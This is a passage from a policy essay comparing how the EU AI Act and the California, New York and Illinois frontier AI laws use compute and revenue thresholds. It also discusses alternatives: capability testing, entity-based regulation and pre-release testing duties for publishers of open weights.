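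California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but it can't change them itself. New York's law gives regulators more freedom by letting them make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

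### The clause New York removed

New York came closest to covering models trained with the help of other models. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The bill text from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

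This clause would not have covered the transfer by Feng and colleagues. The New York State Senate text defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, whereas the transfer used a weak helper to train a stronger student. The transfer also cost about $48 in rented computing, roughly 1/100,000 of the required $5 million.

The clause would have been more useful against the alleged distillation of Claude and GPT models, but it had gaps there too. It applied only if the student model was smaller than its teacher. Frontier companies rarely publish their models' sizes, so a regulator would have had trouble proving that Kimi K3 was smaller than a Claude model. The original law also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so a startup that distilled a single model for $6 million would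 not have been covered.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds. It also replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. In the New York State Senate's text, the amended definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer closely follow California's, so they leave the same gap when one company trains the base model and another post-trains it.

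Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers the same few companies but goes further by requiring large developers to have independent audits. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

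### Applying the laws to three parties

The table applies each law to the publisher of a base model, a group that cheaply post-trains it, and a company that distills a rival's model into its own.

| Law | Publisher of the base model | Group that post-trains it | Company that distills a rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties above 10²³ FLOP; safety duties above 10²⁵ or if the Commission designates the model | Normally none below one-third of the original compute | The same duties as any other provider, based on its own model |
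| California SB 53 | Covered if it used more than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Covered above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Not covered | Possibly covered if its model cost more than $5 million and it had spent over $100 million in total |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Not covered | As in California |
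| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Probably not covered | Probably as in California |

The Illinois entries are less certain because they assume that Illinois courts will interpret the law's definitions according to the most natural reading of California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois law as modeled on California's, but summarizes the definition of a frontier developer simply as anyone who trains a frontier model.

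The publisher's position matters most, since somebody should at least be responsible for a model before others modify it. The EU probably covers the publishers of the largest open-weight models, but the American states may not. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Suppose that Kimi K3 uses the same share, about 90 billion, and learned from 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining would have taken

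6 × 90 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold but about a sixth of the states' threshold. The estimate is rough, and Moonshot's reinforcement learning would add to it. But if the estimate is close, nobody counts as a frontier developer under California law for training one of the strongest models that anybody can download.

Even the EU's threshold can miss a strong model. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which is competitive with a mid-range Claude model, took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train before reinforcement learning. The presumption of systemic risk does not apply unless reinforcement learning added another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

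Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer that exceeds a threshold. The EU relieves open-source developers of some paperwork, but not if their models pose a systemic risk. In California, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which clearly covers publishing its weights. Crowell & Moring says the state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world whose models are accessible to users in those states. States may still find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

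When a developer distills a rival's model, the EU guidelines exclude the compute that trained the rival's model but include the compute that generated its answers, because those answers are private synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the rival's model has 500 billion active parameters, generating the 400 billion tokens in Nathan Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, only 4% of the EU threshold. Distillation therefore makes a model more capable without moving it much closer to the threshold.

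An exception could make a post-training group responsible in the EU. If the publisher clearly prohibits distribution and use in the EU, but a company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission considers that company the model's provider, even if it did no training. Publishers can therefore avoid the Act easily, which would shift the burden to European businesses that may know little about how the model was trained.

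The analysis above assumes that somebody releases the model. The EU rules apply when a provider places a model on the market, which includes some internal uses, such as those that are essential to providing a service to others. A criminal group that trains a model for its own attacks would be very unlikely to notify the Commission, whatever the compute threshold.

### The case for compute thresholds

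Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

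They argued that compute should serve as a first filter that leads to notification and testing, without claiming that it measures danger accurately. The tests would then help determine which precautions are necessary. The EU's system works roughly this way. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can use benchmark results and other evidence to try to convince the Commission that the model is not among the most capable.

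Compute figures can be checked in principle, but regulators may not be equipped to do it. In November 2026, several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their compute use, because the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes their letter and reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. For now, enforcement evidently depends heavily on such requests.

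Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so current thresholds are likely to fail. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model considerably after training without adding much to its compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

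*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) supports her point about improvements after training. It reviews techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and choosing among several of its answers, and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that gets a fivefold boost performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, but the EU still counts it as the smaller model. However, the boosts apply to particular tasks, so the improved model does not match the larger one in every respect.

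Pretraining is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modeling performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, less than half the EU's threshold.

The number of models above a fixed threshold will grow as companies spend more. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. An unchanged threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing efficient models that are just as capable.

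Heim and Koessler's argument holds up reasonably well for the companies that do the largest training runs, and they too wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. But a threshold that catches every large training run can still miss a group that post-trains someone else's model. Updating the threshold does not solve this, because regulators would have to lower the EU's threshold by a factor of 278,000 to cover a run of 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The rules would then cover any training that costs about $48, including students' coursework.

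Regulators could instead count the original model's compute toward the total of anyone who modifies it. This would cover the group in the example if the base model were large enough, but it would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes the same model to summarize patient records. Most such modifications don't affect dangerous capabilities.

### Testing capabilities instead

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of looking at how it was trained. The EU partly does this already. Training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

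The one-third rule for modifiers is also only an indicator of a significant change. If a group spent $48 and made a mediocre model excellent at hacking, the European Commission could argue that the change in capability made the group a provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the group would have a good reply, since the Commission tells the public that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances," specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

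The Commission would also have to learn of the model first. A group working below the compute thresholds currently has no duty to notify it. The Commission can therefore apply a test to the group's model only if someone outside the group discovers the model, perhaps after it appears on a website or is used in an attack.

The EU defines dangerous capability by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises whenever the frontier advances. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier may fall below the standard and still be able to break into a company's network. A fixed test, such as whether a model can complete a particular simulated attack without help, would better address the risk from cheap post-training.

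The cost of required testing depends on who has to test their models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many are modified versions of others. If a test cost $1,000, it would cost about 20 times as much as the transfer by Feng and colleagues, and regulators would learn almost nothing from testing most of these models. A narrower rule could require tests only when somebody releases a modified version of a model already known to be dangerous and the new version is better at coding or biology. That rule would cover a group that publishes its work openly, but it would still burden many honest developers, since improving coding is one of the most common reasons to modify a model.

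### Regulating companies or uses

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on companies rather than individual models. Much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. A rule triggered by a company's annual spending on AI research would cover these practices, and the company could not avoid it by splitting its compute among several models.

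The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois are a partial step toward this idea, since they determine how many duties a frontier developer has. A bill in Congress would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to companies in three tiers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
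| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also a published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending | Also ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

Only about five companies would be in the highest tier. Such rules place almost no burden on ordinary developers, but they also do not cover the group in the example. They apply mainly to the frontier developers, whose lead is supposed to be at risk from everyone else.

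Revenue is also a poor test for publishers of open weights. A company that gives away its best model may earn much less than one that sells access, even though its model is harder to control. Development spending is a better measure, but a regulator can't use an accounting rule to predict what a downloaded model will do after someone retrains it.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses could apply even to a very small group, because they depend on a system's intended purpose rather than its compute. If the group used its retrained model to rank job applicants, for example, it would have to meet the same requirements as a large company. Mayer Brown reports that these rules were postponed and now apply from December 2, 2027. They are of little use against hackers, who do not declare an intended purpose and are already breaking criminal law.

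### Duties for those who publish weights

The publisher of a model's weights is easier to find than the people who will later modify them. Regulators could require the publisher to test, before release, what the model could do if others retrained it and removed its refusals. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025 before it published the weights of GPT-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking, and the company used the results in deciding whether to release it.

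Cheap recipes would make such tests easier. If an outsider can improve a model with 32 GPU-hours, the publisher can afford to try the same recipe with many different helpers. Testing a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost considerably more, but still far less than training it.

The Commission's guidelines contain a good argument for this duty. They make a modifier responsible above the one-third threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. This suggests that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications. Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must already assess that risk continuously, though the guidelines do not clearly require them to retrain a model as an attacker would.

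A duty on publishers would affect the group in the example only indirectly, by changing which models become available for download. It also can't cover training recipes that do not exist yet. A model might pass every test in November and become dangerous the following summer, when somebody publishes a better way to train it.

Ordinary developers would have no forms to fill in, but they could lose access to models. A publisher might delay a release, keep its best model private, or exclude the EU to avoid the tests. University groups and startups that cannot pretrain their own models would lose the most. The duty should therefore probably apply only to models near the frontier, judged by capability as well as compute. That would exempt small models such as Qwen3-1.7B but still cover an efficient model like MAI-Thinking-1 if its developer published the weights.
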